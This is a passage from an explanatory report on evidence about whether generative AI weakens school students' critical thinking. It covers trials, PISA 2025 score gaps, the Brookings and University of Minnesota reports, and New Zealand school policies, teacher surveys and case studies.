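Much of the other research relies on students' self-reports. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) compared 40 people and found that those who used ChatGPT scored 2.95 out of 5 on a four-question scale of mental engagement, while the others scored 4.19. That gap is large, but the scale covers engagement with one task and cannot show how well someone reasons. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared for class with AI differed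 only marginally in "critical thinking awareness" from those who prepared by reading. The AI group also did worse at designing lessons, although the researchers hadn't assigned trainees to the groups at random.

People's ratings of their own critical thinking can be misleading. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), researchers asked people how critically they used AI and gave them the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The self-ratings explained about 1 percent of the variation in scores. The test itself may partly explain this weak relationship, because it also depends on skill with numbers and many people have seen the puzzles before. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), students rated themselves higher on several measures after a course with AI, but their demonstrated performance did not improve.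 Only 17 students passed the attention check both times, so the study could easily have missed a real change.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports a much larger experiment that the company ran with Bocconi University in Italy. More than 1,000 students completed a realistic assignment, and access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved their work in different ways. The training is promising for schools. But the researchers judged only the assignment itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit of ChatGPT remains when students work without it. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT, which is a reason to wait for independent researchers to repeat the result.

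The boldest claim of a benefit comes from a paper that has since been retracted. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a positive effect on students' performance and "higher-order thinking", a term that includes critical thinking. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous errors in how they extracted data from those studies. The journal issued a *Retraction Note* (2026) in April 2026, and NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reports that the editor no longer had confidence in the analysis.

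### Do the results apply to New Zealand classrooms?

The Turkish trial is probably the best match for New Zealand secondary schools. Its students were about the same age as those in Years 10 to 12, and the plain chatbot resembled the tools New Zealand students can use at home. The mechanism should also apply widely, because students anywhere have to practise algebra to learn it. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because a few supervised maths sessions in one school are a poor guide to years of homework in several subjects.

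The undergraduate results need more caution when applied to school students. University students have years of practice in reading, writing and judging their own understanding, and they can use a chatbot's explanation to extend what they know. A 13-year-old knows less and so is less likely to notice a wrong or shallow answer. That could make AI more harmful for younger students, but it could also make a good explanation more valuable to them.

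Incentives differ too, because the mark in an internal NCEA assessment depends on the finished work, which students may do partly at home. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student has AI write the essay when it can write a good enough one, but is less likely to do so the more they value knowledge for its own sake. Students therefore have more reason to offload a high-stakes report written at home than work in a laboratory session that ends with a test. Large shares of the secondary students in ERO's survey use AI to understand content or to write for them, so both helpful and harmful uses are common.

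The AI has also changed. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, and by 2026 students had far more capable models. Better models explain more clearly and make fewer mistakes, but they also complete more of students' work well enough to hand in. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in effects between versions of ChatGPT or between shorter and longer studies. This gives slight support for using older trials, but the meta-analysis covers only universities and may have missed modest differences.

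Better evidence for early secondary students may come from England. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds research in schools, plans three randomised trials for spring and summer 2027. One will compare Google's Guided Learning mode with ordinary homework support in Year 9 maths over six weeks. Another will compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI for science revision in Year 10, with a test one to two weeks later. In the third, Year 9 students will learn biology with or without AI, and researchers will measure their recall after about three weeks and how well they judge when to hand a task to AI. The results should be much more useful to New Zealand schools than another laboratory study of undergraduates. But the tests are in maths and science, so they may not show whether AI affects critical thinking in general.

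## What do test scores and surveys from other countries show?

On average across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, 15-year-olds who regularly draft their writing with AI score lower in science than those who never do. The gap in New Zealand looks wider than average. AI may be holding these students back, but weaker students may also be more likely to use it, and the test results can't distinguish between these explanations. Two American reviews reached firmer conclusions about harm than the Education Review Office (ERO) did, but both reviews relied heavily on people's judgement.

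### What PISA measured

The OECD runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which 15-year-olds take supervised tests in science, reading and mathematics and answer a questionnaire about their lives and schooling. The latest results, which it published on 8 September 2026, cover more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. In New Zealand, just over 5,000 students at 133 English-medium schools sat the tests in Term 2 or Term 3 of 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *PISA 2025*.

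PISA has a clear advantage over ERO's survey because it tests what students can do. But its data on AI still rely on students' own reports of how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT for four kinds of schoolwork. The percentages in the table come from the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, and the score patterns come from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the main PISA report.

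| Use of chatbots | At least weekly, OECD (%) | At least weekly, Scotland (%) | Science scores across the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 45.5 | 29.8 | Weekly users level with non-users; daily and occasional users lower |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31.2 | 16.1 | Non-users highest, then monthly and weekly users |
| Summarising a text they had to read | 29.7 | 15.5 | Non-users highest, then monthly and weekly users |
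| Drafting texts for writing assignments | 28.8 | 12.5 | Non-users highest; monthly and weekly users have less of an edge over other users |

Fourteen percent of students across the OECD, and 32 percent in Scotland, never or almost never used a chatbot for any of these purposes. *PISA 2025*, a Ministry of Education report on computational problem solving (Song, 2026), found that New Zealand students also reported relatively low use by international standards. ERO's finding that 82 percent of secondary students use AI for schoolwork does not necessarily contradict this. ERO surveyed students several months later, probably counted more kinds of software, and did not ask how often they used it. Even with many users, a country can rank low if students elsewhere use AI more.

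### How large are the score differences?

For the OECD as a whole, the largest published gap in scores between students who rarely use AI and those who use it often is for drafting. Students who never or almost never draft with AI averaged 509 in science, while those who do so every day or almost every day averaged 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), a summary by the OECD's director for education, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning, which would make the 28-point gap worth about 1.4 years.

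The pattern is different when students use AI "to help me learn". Weekly users score about the same as non-users, while students who use it almost daily, or twice a month or less, score lower than non-users. The Star reports that weekly users outperform everyone else, including non-users, but the OECD chapter describes weekly users and non-users as similar after adjustment for background.

The 28-point gap is adjusted for socio-economic status. In effect, the OECD estimated what each group would score if its students came from equally well-off families. This adjustment probably widens the gap, because richer students tend to score higher and the OECD found that frequent AI users, who score lower, tend to come from better-off families and non-users from poorer ones. Family background is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

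The OECD also analysed each use of AI separately. A student who drafts essays with a chatbot every day probably uses it for summaries and research too, so the 28 points reflect all of that use, not just drafting. More importantly, the OECD did not adjust for how well students were doing before they started using AI, because PISA tests each student only once and has no earlier scores.

### New Zealand's figures

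New Zealand students who drafted writing assignments with AI on "a fairly regular or daily basis" scored 36 points lower in science, according to Schleicher. The gap in Canada was 29 points, and the OECD average gap for specific tasks like this one was about 20. Schleicher does not say whether the 36-point gap is adjusted for family background. It is not directly comparable with the 28-point gap above, which compares only daily users with non-users.

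The two New Zealand groups' scores overlap a lot despite the 36-point gap. The OECD originally scaled PISA scores to have a standard deviation of 100. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen regular user would outscore a randomly chosen student from the comparison group about 40 percent of the time, so a teacher could not tell from a student's science mark whether that student drafts with AI.

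The New Zealand sample is also flawed because too few students took part, and New Zealand was one of five countries that had to check whether this had skewed the results. According to Education Counts, the Ministry's statistics website, the schools represented the country well but the students leaned slightly towards higher achievers. *Science, maths students turn around 20y of decline in international tests* (Gerritsen, 2026) quotes the Ministry's estimate that this may have raised the national scores by 10 to 15 points. The true AI gap is wider than 36 points if the missing students were mostly low scorers who rely on AI, and narrower if they were mostly low scorers who don't use it.

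### Do struggling students turn to AI more?

One teacher told ERO that struggling students go straight to AI. If so, low achievement leads to AI use and not the other way round, which researchers call reverse causation.

A moderate tendency for weaker students to draft with AI more often is enough to produce a gap as large as the OECD's. The table describes 1,000 made-up students whose scores AI has not affected. Stronger students average 540 points and weaker students 460, and the weaker students are twice as likely to draft with AI.

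| | Draft with AI regularly | Do not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 stronger students | 100 | 400 | 540 |
| 500 weaker students | 200 | 300 | 460 |
| Average score of the column | 487 | 506 | |

The regular users score 19 points lower, close to the 20 points in Schleicher's summary. They make up 30 percent of the students, close to the real OECD figure of 28.8 percent. Adjusting for family income would not remove the gap if rich and poor families had equal shares of weaker students.

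The size of the New Zealand gap is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so the students had been able to use it for less than three years when they sat the tests. The gap of 36 points is equivalent to 1.8 years of learning by the OECD's rule of thumb. To cause the whole gap, AI would have had to prevent well over half of the science learning these students would normally have done in that time, mainly by writing assignments for them. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial lowered students' scores by about 0.19 standard deviations on material they had just practised, roughly half the size of this gap. Some of the difference between users and non-users very probably existed before any of them had used a chatbot.

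Results from other countries also suggest that the link between AI use and test scores depends largely on which students use it. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI every week or every day scored 24 and 21 points higher, respectively, than their classmates, according to Schleicher. More than 40 percent of students in both places used AI this way. Regular users may be fairly ordinary students where the habit is that common, but may more often be students who are behind or short of time where it is rarer or schools discourage it. Two places are too few to establish this, but if AI did the same harm everywhere, something else would have to differ between Thailand and New Zealand to explain why regular users scored higher in one and lower in the other.

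Weekly users often do better than occasional ones, but this may be because they are more motivated. The OECD found that students who use AI weekly generally report the most intrinsic motivation, or desire to learn for its own sake, and such students might do well even without a chatbot. The OECD suggests that "moderate and intentional use" may go with better performance. However, the questionnaire asked only how often students used AI and for which tasks, so a weekly user could be following a careful plan or copying one assignment a week.

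Daily users report more curiosity than other students, which doesn't fit the idea that heavy users are simply lazy. They may be curious students who ask a chatbot a lot of questions, or students who tend to choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

The Star reports that, among daily users, students whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher. But better-off students are more likely to get such lessons, so the gap may partly reflect their background. In a note to its chapter, the OECD says it found no link between these lessons and science scores across students as a whole, after allowing for the social background of students and schools. The lessons may still be worthwhile, but PISA does not show that they raise scores.

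Comparing whole countries is even less informative. Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but differences in AI use account for only 16 percent of the variation in scores between countries. Students in Singapore use AI a lot and have the second-highest science score in the world, while students in Japan use it little and do nearly as well.

None of this shows that AI is harmless. The OECD says only that the patterns "do not necessarily imply a negative impact". Both explanations could be true at once if struggling students turn to AI, practise less and fall further behind. The Star mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June 2026, in which AI cut homework time and raised homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results.

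### Did PISA find a decline in critical thinking?

PISA doesn't give a separate score for critical thinking, but some of its questions come closer to measuring it than the algebra and grammar tests in most AI experiments. Students at the top levels in science can find flaws in the methods and evidence behind a claim and justify a decision in an unfamiliar situation. In the harder reading questions, students have to judge how reliable a text is or combine evidence from several texts.

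The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports particularly steep falls in students' reading since 2022, including in evaluating information and thinking critically about a text. Average reading scores across the OECD fell by 14 points from 2022 to 2025. "Hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled to 9 percent between 2018 and 2025.

Reading scores across the OECD have fallen by 28 points over ten years, and about half of that fall came before ChatGPT existed. Schleicher says most of the recent falls had already shown up in 2016 and 2021 in PIRLS, a reading test of nine- and ten-year-olds. Those children could not have been using chatbots, so AI did not start the decline, though it may have made it worse since then. In the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) says PISA found that AI "has led to a decline"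 in several skills, but the OECD makes no such claim.

New Zealand's PISA scores hardly changed. Gerritsen reports that reading fell by four points to 497, a record low, while science rose by five to 509 and maths by one to 480. None of these changes was statistically significant. If AI had badly damaged the reasoning of most New Zealand teenagers by the middle of 2025, some sign of it should have appeared in these scores. The national average could easily hide a smaller effect, or one confined to heavy users. The scores also can't show what has happened since mid-2025, and ERO did not survey teachers until early 2026.

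Most New Zealand students know that they should check what they read. Across the OECD, 83 percent of students agreed that information from one source should be checked against other reliable sources before it is accepted, and the share in New Zealand was higher. But teachers in ERO's report described students who accept AI answers without checking them. Both accounts can be accurate, because agreeing that sources need checking takes much less effort than checking them, especially when an assignment is due the next day.

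### The Brookings report

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, by Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop and colleagues. They accept that AI can save teachers time, adapt lessons to individual students and help dyslexic children to read. But they conclude that for now these benefits "pale in comparison" to the risks, as Newsday (2026) reports.

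*What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (fitzyhistory, 2026), a largely favourable blog post, lists the sources for the year-long Brookings study as 505 participants in 50 countries, more than 400 research articles and a Delphi panel. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own, which stops the most forceful person from deciding the result. The study's participants included students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists. There were only about ten per country on average, so the interviews, like ERO's, can't show how common any concern was.

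The Brookings team called its work a "premortem", according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). In a premortem, people imagine that a project has failed and try to work out why. This is a good way to find risks in time to prevent them, but a poor way to estimate how likely they are or to weigh them against benefits that people have not tried as hard to imagine.

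Brookings puts harm to children's cognitive development at the top of its list of risks. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes a "doom loop" in which students hand more and more of their thinking to AI until their abilities decline in a way more often seen in ageing brains. The first part of this account fits the experiments, in which some students practised less and learned less. But the claim of decline goes well beyond them, because the school trials did not show students losing an ability they already had.

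The Brookings researchers also say that the damage AI has already done is "daunting", though "fixable". But Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education* reports that they acknowledge having little rigorous evidence that follows students over time. Without such evidence, it is hard to know how much damage has occurred or how much of it AI caused.

The most serious published objection comes from Penuel (2026), who praises the report's breadth in *NEPC Review* but says it "does not systematically weigh evidence". A systematic review sets rules in advance for which studies to include and gives more weight to the stronger ones. Without that weighting, a survey of a few dozen students can count for as much as a large randomised trial. Penuel also criticises Brookings for not making clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations.

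Brookings's conclusion about learning is hard to reconcile with the 14 randomised trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which AI produced a modest average gain. But Brookings also considered safety, emotional development and trust between students and teachers, which those trials did not measure. A parent could accept that AI tutoring raises maths scores and still agree with Brookings's overall conclusion.

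### The University of Minnesota report

Learning scientists at the University of Minnesota published a warning in October 2026 that focuses more on how people learn. Panayiota Kendeou, a professor of educational psychology, and her colleagues surveyed experts about AI. According to MPR News' *University of Minnesota report warns student AI use poses 'severe' threat* (2026), the experts widely agreed that introducing students to AI in certain contexts could cause "severe and one-sided" disruption to important parts of learning.

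Readers of the headline could easily miss that the experts were talking about what could happen in certain contexts. The researchers warned about "casual, careless use" of general-purpose tools, which they argued can threaten both the processes that fix new ideas in memory and the higher-order thinking needed to apply those ideas in new ways. They also suggested that students who already have the basic skills could benefit from using AI to test their ideas or extend an argument.

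The researchers found little high-quality research on how AI affects learning, so the experts must have relied largely on what they knew about learning in general, such as the need to practise a skill to acquire it. That knowledge is well established and gives good reason to expect some harm when AI does the practice, but schools can't use it to predict how large the harm will be. "Severe" is the experts' judgement, and nobody can convert it into PISA points or standard deviations. Experts can also agree because they have read the same few studies.

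Kendeou advises letting students work independently first, so that they can develop their own ideas and skills. The Berlin experiment seems to count against this, because students gained less if they had to read alone for ten minutes first. But its participants were university students, and Kendeou was mainly concerned with children who are still learning to put their thoughts into writing. Ten minutes is also a much shorter delay than the one she has in mind.

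### How do these conclusions compare with ERO's?

ERO and both American groups agree that AI can support learning and that students lose out when it does their thinking for them, but they differ in how far they take these views.

| | ERO | Brookings | University of Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Surveys and interviews in New Zealand schools | Interviews, research articles and an expert panel | Survey of experts |
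| Conclusion | AI could help, but many teachers see harm to critical thinking | Risks currently outweigh benefits | Careless use could severely disrupt learning |
| Where concern is greatest | Secondary students | Children's development in general | Primary students |

Brookings makes the strongest claims, because it judges AI in education overall and treats serious harm as having already happened. ERO did not weigh the benefits against the risks in this way. Minnesota's experts said more than ERO about how the harm could come about and how bad it could be, but they described it as a possibility, while ERO's teachers said they were already seeing it.

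None of the three groups behind these reports ran its own test of students. Each gathered people's judgements, and two drew on an overlapping body of published research, so the reports are not three separate confirmations that AI damages thinking. Their agreement shows that the worry is widespread among people who know schools and learning well, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But it adds little to the evidence from the experiments and PISA on whether the worry is right.

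Minnesota's experts were most worried about primary students, while in New Zealand secondary teachers were much more likely than primary teachers to report harm to critical thinking. Both could be right. The experts were considering what would happen if young children used AI carelessly, whereas New Zealand's primary teachers were reporting on children who rarely used it on their own, as far as the teachers could see. But these teachers miss much of this independent use, so their lower level of concern is only weak reassurance. The data don't include the youngest children, because ERO surveyed no students below Year 5 and PISA tests only 15-year-olds.

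## How are New Zealand schools and teachers managing AI?

Most New Zealand schools leave individual teachers to decide how students may use AI in class. The main exception is NCEA assessment, where NZQA's rules are binding and nearly every secondary school has a policy or is writing one. Nearly all school leaders and most teachers use AI for their own work, and far more teachers find it a help than a hindrance. A few schools have trained their staff, approved particular tools and taught students how to use them, but there is no evidence yet on whether those students think better as a result.

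### Who makes the rules?

New Zealand's Ministry of Education advises schools on AI but leaves most decisions to them, including whether to use it and which tools to choose. It first issued guidance in 2023 and updated it in Term 1 of 2026. *Generative AI*, the Ministry's web page for schools, advises teachers to check whatever AI produces, keep personal information out of AI tools and respect age limits. ChatGPT's users, for example, must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they are 18.

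A primary school doesn't need an AI policy, but a school that assesses students for NCEA must have an authenticity policy that covers AI. This difference probably explains why RNZ's *Government should match enthusiasm for AI with investment in teachers* (2025) reported that the Ministry had told schools they "must have a policy", while ERO describes AI policies as optional.

NZQA bans generative AI in external assessment. In internal assessment, whether students can use it depends on the achievement standard (NCEA's description of what a student must know or do to earn a set of credits) and its conditions. NZQA worries most about standards that assess planning, research, ideas or original expression. Asking a chatbot for ideas can be allowed in one subject but break the rules in another, where the ideas are part of what the teacher is marking. Where a standard allows AI, students must acknowledge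 using it, and NZQA treats failing to do so as a breach of authenticity.

The outright ban covers the smaller part of the qualification. Internal work had provided 80 percent of the previous year's NCEA credits when NZQA told MPs that AI put the integrity of internal assessment at risk, according to RNZ's *Artificial intelligence exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025). Schools depend heavily on teachers' judgement for internal work. NZQA warns them not to rely only on software that claims to detect AI text, and recommends supervision and careful task design. According to PENZ's *Guidance for Teachers and HODs in Aotearoa PE Contexts*, written for physical education teachers, the conditions for internal work as of 2025 are that the teacher must oversee the use of AI, and the student must show that they understand the work and reference any help from AI.

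The Ministry also suggests that work counts as a student's "own" only if the student has shown the knowledge or skill independently and can repeat it in a different context. A student who solves equations with a chatbot but can't solve similar ones alone would not meet this standard, even if they declared the chatbot. Teachers can check by setting a similar task under supervision, though this takes lesson time.

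The Teaching Council, the professional body for teachers, added AI to its 2026 standards. Teachers don't have to use AI, but those who do must use it safely, ethically and in ways that support learning. From 2027 the standards will form part of teachers' appraisals and the renewal of their practising certificates, so they carry more weight for an individual teacher than the Ministry's advice. They are as general as that advice, though, and schools still have to work out how to apply them in a particular classroom, such as Year 6.

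### What counts as a strategic approach?

The Education Review Office (ERO) sorts schools by whether they have a strategic approach to AI, meaning a whole-school plan for how staff and students should use it. ERO associates this approach with clear guidance, trained staff and structured opportunities to practise. It puts about three in four schools in the unplanned group, which has no such approach, but doesn't say how it arrived at that share.

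The figure of about three in four probably comes from a single survey question. In its summary edition, the Education Review Office first supports it by reporting that 28 percent of leaders have a policy or guidance on teachers' use of AI for teaching, which leaves the remaining 72 percent.

If this is the basis, the "unplanned" label understates how much some schools have planned, and "strategic" overstates it for others. Another 41 percent of leaders said their school was developing such a policy, so more than half of the unplanned group had started planning. A school with a one-page policy and no training would count as strategic. The share of unplanned schools also depends on which policy is counted. If schools were judged by whether they have a policy on students' use of AI in assessment, 64 percent of all schools would be unplanned, but only 23 percent of secondary schools.

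### Which policies do schools have?

The table gives the percentage of leaders who reported each kind of policy. The last column gives the percentage of all leaders who said their school was developing one.

| Policy on | All | Primary | Secondary | In development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' use of AI for teaching | 28 | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| Teachers' use of AI for assessment | 23 | 17 | 41 | 40 |
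| Privacy and security in teachers' use | 28 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Students' use of AI for learning | 31 | 26 | 46 | 33 |
| Students' use of AI for assessment | 36 | 22 | 77 | 24 |

(In its summary edition, ERO gives 26 percent as the overall figure for students' use of AI for learning. That is the figure for primary schools.)

Secondary schools are far ahead of primary schools in developing policies on students' use of AI for assessment, the one area where NZQA requires a policy. Higher stakes probably explain some of the difference, but secondary schools are much less advanced in areas without a requirement. Despite the requirement, 21 percent of secondary leaders said they were still developing their assessment policy, though some may have been adding AI to an older authenticity policy.

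Large schools are more than twice as likely as small ones to have a policy on teachers' use of AI for teaching (34 percent compared with 15 percent). A principal who also teaches has little time to write one. Not having a policy may matter less in a school with three teachers, who can agree on the rules by talking to each other, than in one with a hundred.

Hastings Boys' High School's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, for example, requires assessed work to be the student's own, requires students to acknowledge AI where appropriate, and bans entering personal data into AI tools. Mount Aspiring College's *Guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence at MAC* (2026) allows the school to monitor AI use on its network, and the college plans to review the rules every year.

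General rules like these leave the hard cases to the teacher. If a student writes an essay and a chatbot suggests a better order for the paragraphs, one teacher may consider the essay the student's own work and another may not. Secondary students told ERO that expectations differ between teachers, even within the same subject. Thirty-six percent of secondary leaders said individual teachers make their own rules for students.

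Secondary students find the policies less useful than their teachers do. Among secondary teachers, 66 percent said the rules on AI in assessment were useful, compared with 43 percent of students. In primary schools, 46 percent of students but only 26 percent of teachers found the rules on AI in learning useful, and most of the teachers (68 percent) were unsure. One primary school made its rules easier to follow with a traffic light system, which it developed with students. Red means no AI, yellow means limited use with the teacher supervising, and green means the task calls for AI. The teacher has to choose a colour for each task, so students don't have to interpret a general policy themselves.

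Many schools have rules about using AI but teach students little about how to use it. Fifty-seven percent of teachers said they explicitly teach students about AI, but only 4 percent do so to a great extent. Thirty-one percent of leaders said their school teaches it. Three-quarters of secondary teachers show students how to use AI appropriately for schoolwork, compared with 31 percent of primary teachers. These teachers mostly do it in passing during other lessons.

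### Who has read the national guidance?

More than half of leaders (53 percent) and nearly three-quarters of teachers (73 percent) had not looked at the Ministry's guidance. Most of those teachers didn't know it existed. Among the 27 percent who had seen it, 64 percent found it useful, so

0.27 × 0.64 ≈ 17 percent

of all teachers had seen the guidance and found it useful. In primary schools, 83 percent had not looked at it.

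More people had looked at NZQA's guidance, but a quarter of secondary leaders and 55 percent of secondary teachers had not. This is more worrying because the rules behind the guidance are binding. Some of these teachers may teach only Years 9 and 10, and others may know the rules from their school's own assessment policy. Of those who had read the guidance, 80 percent of leaders and 72 percent of teachers found it useful, perhaps because it deals with decisions they have to make.

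About half of leaders and teachers said they lacked clear guidance on using AI. Some suggested a checklist of what a school policy should include. The Ministry of Education already lists seven topics for such a policy, including principles, risks, privacy, teacher training and review. Leaders who want a checklist may not have seen this list, or may want to know what to write under each heading. They also want to know which tools are safe, which the Ministry's page doesn't cover.

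### How do leaders and teachers use AI?

Ninety-three percent of school leaders use AI in their work. They mainly use it to draft messages and other documents (80 percent), summarise information (70 percent) and create learning resources (66 percent). Nearly half use it to write school policies. Far fewer use it for timetables (18 percent) or budgets (9 percent). One secondary school leader photographed students' comments and had AI write up the main points for the school's strategic plan.

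In New Zealand, 88 percent of primary teachers and 82 percent of secondary teachers use AI. Of those who do, 79 percent use it to tailor teaching resources and 65 percent to plan lessons. A teacher might ask for the same text at three reading levels, or for a story with the students as characters. Many also use AI to understand the new curriculum. More primary teachers use it for English (73 percent) than for mathematics (51 percent) or science (41 percent).

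Seventy-three percent of teachers said they were quite or very confident using AI for work, but 45 percent said they didn't know enough to use AI tools properly. These figures add up to 118 percent, so if the same teachers answered both questions, at least 18 percent said both. ERO heard that teachers feel more confident using AI for routine planning than for assessment, which could explain the overlap.

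Privacy is a weak point. One leader was sure that most teachers in the school used AI tools without checking whether it was OK. Several primary leaders told ERO that teachers vary in how well they understand the risks, such as those of uploading photographs of students to make classroom materials.

### Does AI save teachers time?

Overall, 55 percent of teachers said using AI had made their job easier, and 7 percent said it had made it harder. Secondary teachers benefit less and get more extra work, as the table of percentages shows.

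| | Primary teachers | Secondary teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Job easier | 65 | 46 |
| Job harder | 1 | 13 |
| Less time tailoring resources | 61 | 61 |
| Less time planning lessons | 59 | 44 |
| More time checking that work is authentic | under 10 | 56 |

The last row is probably about students' use of AI, although ERO presents it as an effect of "using AI". A teacher's own use is unlikely to make a student's essay take longer to check. This ambiguity may explain why so few secondary teachers said their job was harder. When asked about using AI, they may have thought of the worksheets it writes for them and not the time they spend trying to work out who wrote an assignment.

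ERO reports whether teachers spend more or less time on each task, but not by how much. If a teacher saves an hour on planning but spends two more on checking, the survey would record one gain and one loss, not the overall loss of an hour. A randomised trial could measure the time directly, and ERO notes that one is under way in 86 UK primary schools to test whether an AI lesson planner called Aila saves time without lowering quality. Results are due by the end of 2026, but they won't cover the checking that secondary teachers complain about.

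Secondary teachers who come across misuse are 5.5 times more likely than others to say that checking takes longer. If ERO means this literally, and 77 percent of secondary teachers come across misuse, then about 69 percent of those who do say checking takes longer, compared with about 13 percent of the rest. Finding misuse gives a teacher a reason to check more, and checking more turns up more misuse, so the figure doesn't show which comes first.

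Teachers question students about finished work and read their drafts. The Education Review Office reports in its guide for secondary schools that some students also have to hand in brainstorming, notes and learning journals. Some schools have moved internal assessments into class or gone back to pen and paper, which takes teaching time. Other schools can't afford secure online assessment platforms.

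One secondary leader at a school that was strict about AI worried that its students were "getting a tougher road in NCEA" than students at schools that had decided AI was too hard to deal with. If that is right, students at schools that police AI carefully will get lower grades for the same ability, which gives every school a reason to check less.

### Should AI mark students' work?

Twenty-two percent of teachers use AI for marking and feedback. The parents ERO spoke to broadly accepted AI for finding patterns in achievement data, but didn't want it to assess individual students. The Ministry similarly advises teachers to use AI to support their judgement when marking, not to replace it.

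NZQA has gone further with its own tests, using marking software trained on thousands of earlier writing responses, according to its *Embracing AI in student assessments*. Human markers double-checked more than a third of the results from May 2025, especially those close to the pass mark, and NZQA used the human mark where it differed from the software's.

NZQA's AI marking is much safer than a teacher pasting an essay into a general chatbot, so it is not a good argument for wider use of AI marking by teachers. In August 2025, the Auckland Secondary Principals Association told RNZ it was "dangerous" to suggest that teachers could use AI to mark most student work, and asked for training and funding to match the government's enthusiasm. A union gave a similar warning in the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

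Letting AI do the marking would save teachers time, but it would also make them worse at telling who wrote a piece of work, because they learn how each student normally writes largely by reading students' work.

### A primary school that limits AI by year level

The primary case study is a large urban school for Years 1 to 8 in a well-off community. Its leaders wanted to set expectations before students' habits had formed. They surveyed teachers about which AI tools they used, how confident they were and what support they needed. They also surveyed and interviewed students in Years 7 and 8. These students reported more confidence with AI than the teachers did, and many already used it for feedback, editing and research.

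The school made an associate principal its AI champion, who learns about AI and helps colleagues use it. The champion took a sabbatical in 2024 to study AI tools and attend seminars. At the start of 2025, the champion and an outside IT provider trained the teachers, who then had time to experiment. One PE teacher used AI to help organise the swimming programme. The school allows more than one AI product, and the champion or the principal reviews each tool before anyone may use it.

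Leaders then wrote a policy that drew on the surveys. Students in Years 1 to 4 may not use AI, those in Years 5 and 6 may use it very little, and those in Years 7 and 8 may use it with a teacher's permission for things like brainstorming and outlining. No one may have it complete their work. The Education Review Office says teachers show students how to write prompts, judge the answers and use AI feedback. Teachers watch students' screens with monitoring software. When a student misuses AI, teachers first talk with the student, then restrict access if necessary, and contact parents about serious or repeated cases.

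The ban for the youngest children fits the University of Minnesota researchers' advice to let students work independently first. Letting students in Years 7 and 8 use AI to brainstorm and outline is more debatable. Deciding what to say, and in what order, is a large part of learning to write, and an 11-year-old who gets an outline from AI may skip the hardest thinking in the task. The school tells students that AI must never replace their own thinking, but teachers still have to decide which parts of a task count as thinking.

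### A secondary school that trains its staff

The secondary case study is a large urban girls' school, also in a well-off community. It too began by surveying staff and students. Students said they used AI to understand course content, plan their study and get feedback. Teachers feared that students short of time used it to avoid the struggle that helps them learn. Some teachers had gone back to pen and paper, while others were building AI into their lessons.

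The school's AI lead designed a teacher training programme with beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. New staff take it when they join, and champions in each subject area help their colleagues. The lead updates the material as the technology changes.

At one school, all Year 9 students take four modules on how AI works, its risks and benefits, and the school's rules. They compare AI answers with other sources, look for mistakes and discuss whose point of view is missing. The school pays particular attention to gender bias. These lessons come closer to teaching critical thinking than rules about cheating do, because students practise judging information.

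Staff and students may use only tools the school has approved for their privacy, educational value and suitability for students' ages. Students may use AI in an assessment only if the teacher explicitly allows it, and must declare that the work they hand in is authentic. The school uses secure assessment platforms and blocks VPNs, which students can use to get around its internet filters. One teacher asks students who want to use a tool, "What is the educational benefit?" and refuses if they can't answer.

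### Would this work in other schools?

ERO presents both schools as good examples, but gives no results to show that their students think better, learn more or cheat less than students elsewhere. It reports that staff at the secondary school feel more confident, and that students at both schools are more likely to ask teachers for advice. These changes would be worthwhile, but the evidence for them comes from people who built the programmes or work with them. ERO also writes that the primary school's approach makes students less likely to rely on AI to do their work, but it doesn't report any measurement of this.

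Even good test results would be hard to interpret, because students in well-off communities tend to score higher anyway, and a school that can spare a senior teacher for a sabbatical probably does other things well too. Small and rural schools told ERO that they struggle even to get training. A school that relies on one person for its AI expertise can lose most of it when that person leaves, so ERO suggests having an AI lead in each department or teaching team.

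The secondary school could test its Year 9 modules quite cheaply. It could randomly assign half the classes to take them in Term 1 and the rest in Term 3, then have every student judge unfamiliar sources without AI in Term 2. If the first group did clearly better, other schools would have a good reason to copy the modules. The result is hard to predict from the experiments with university students, in which written advice on using AI well raised test scores in one study and made no difference in another.

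### Teachers who refuse to use AI

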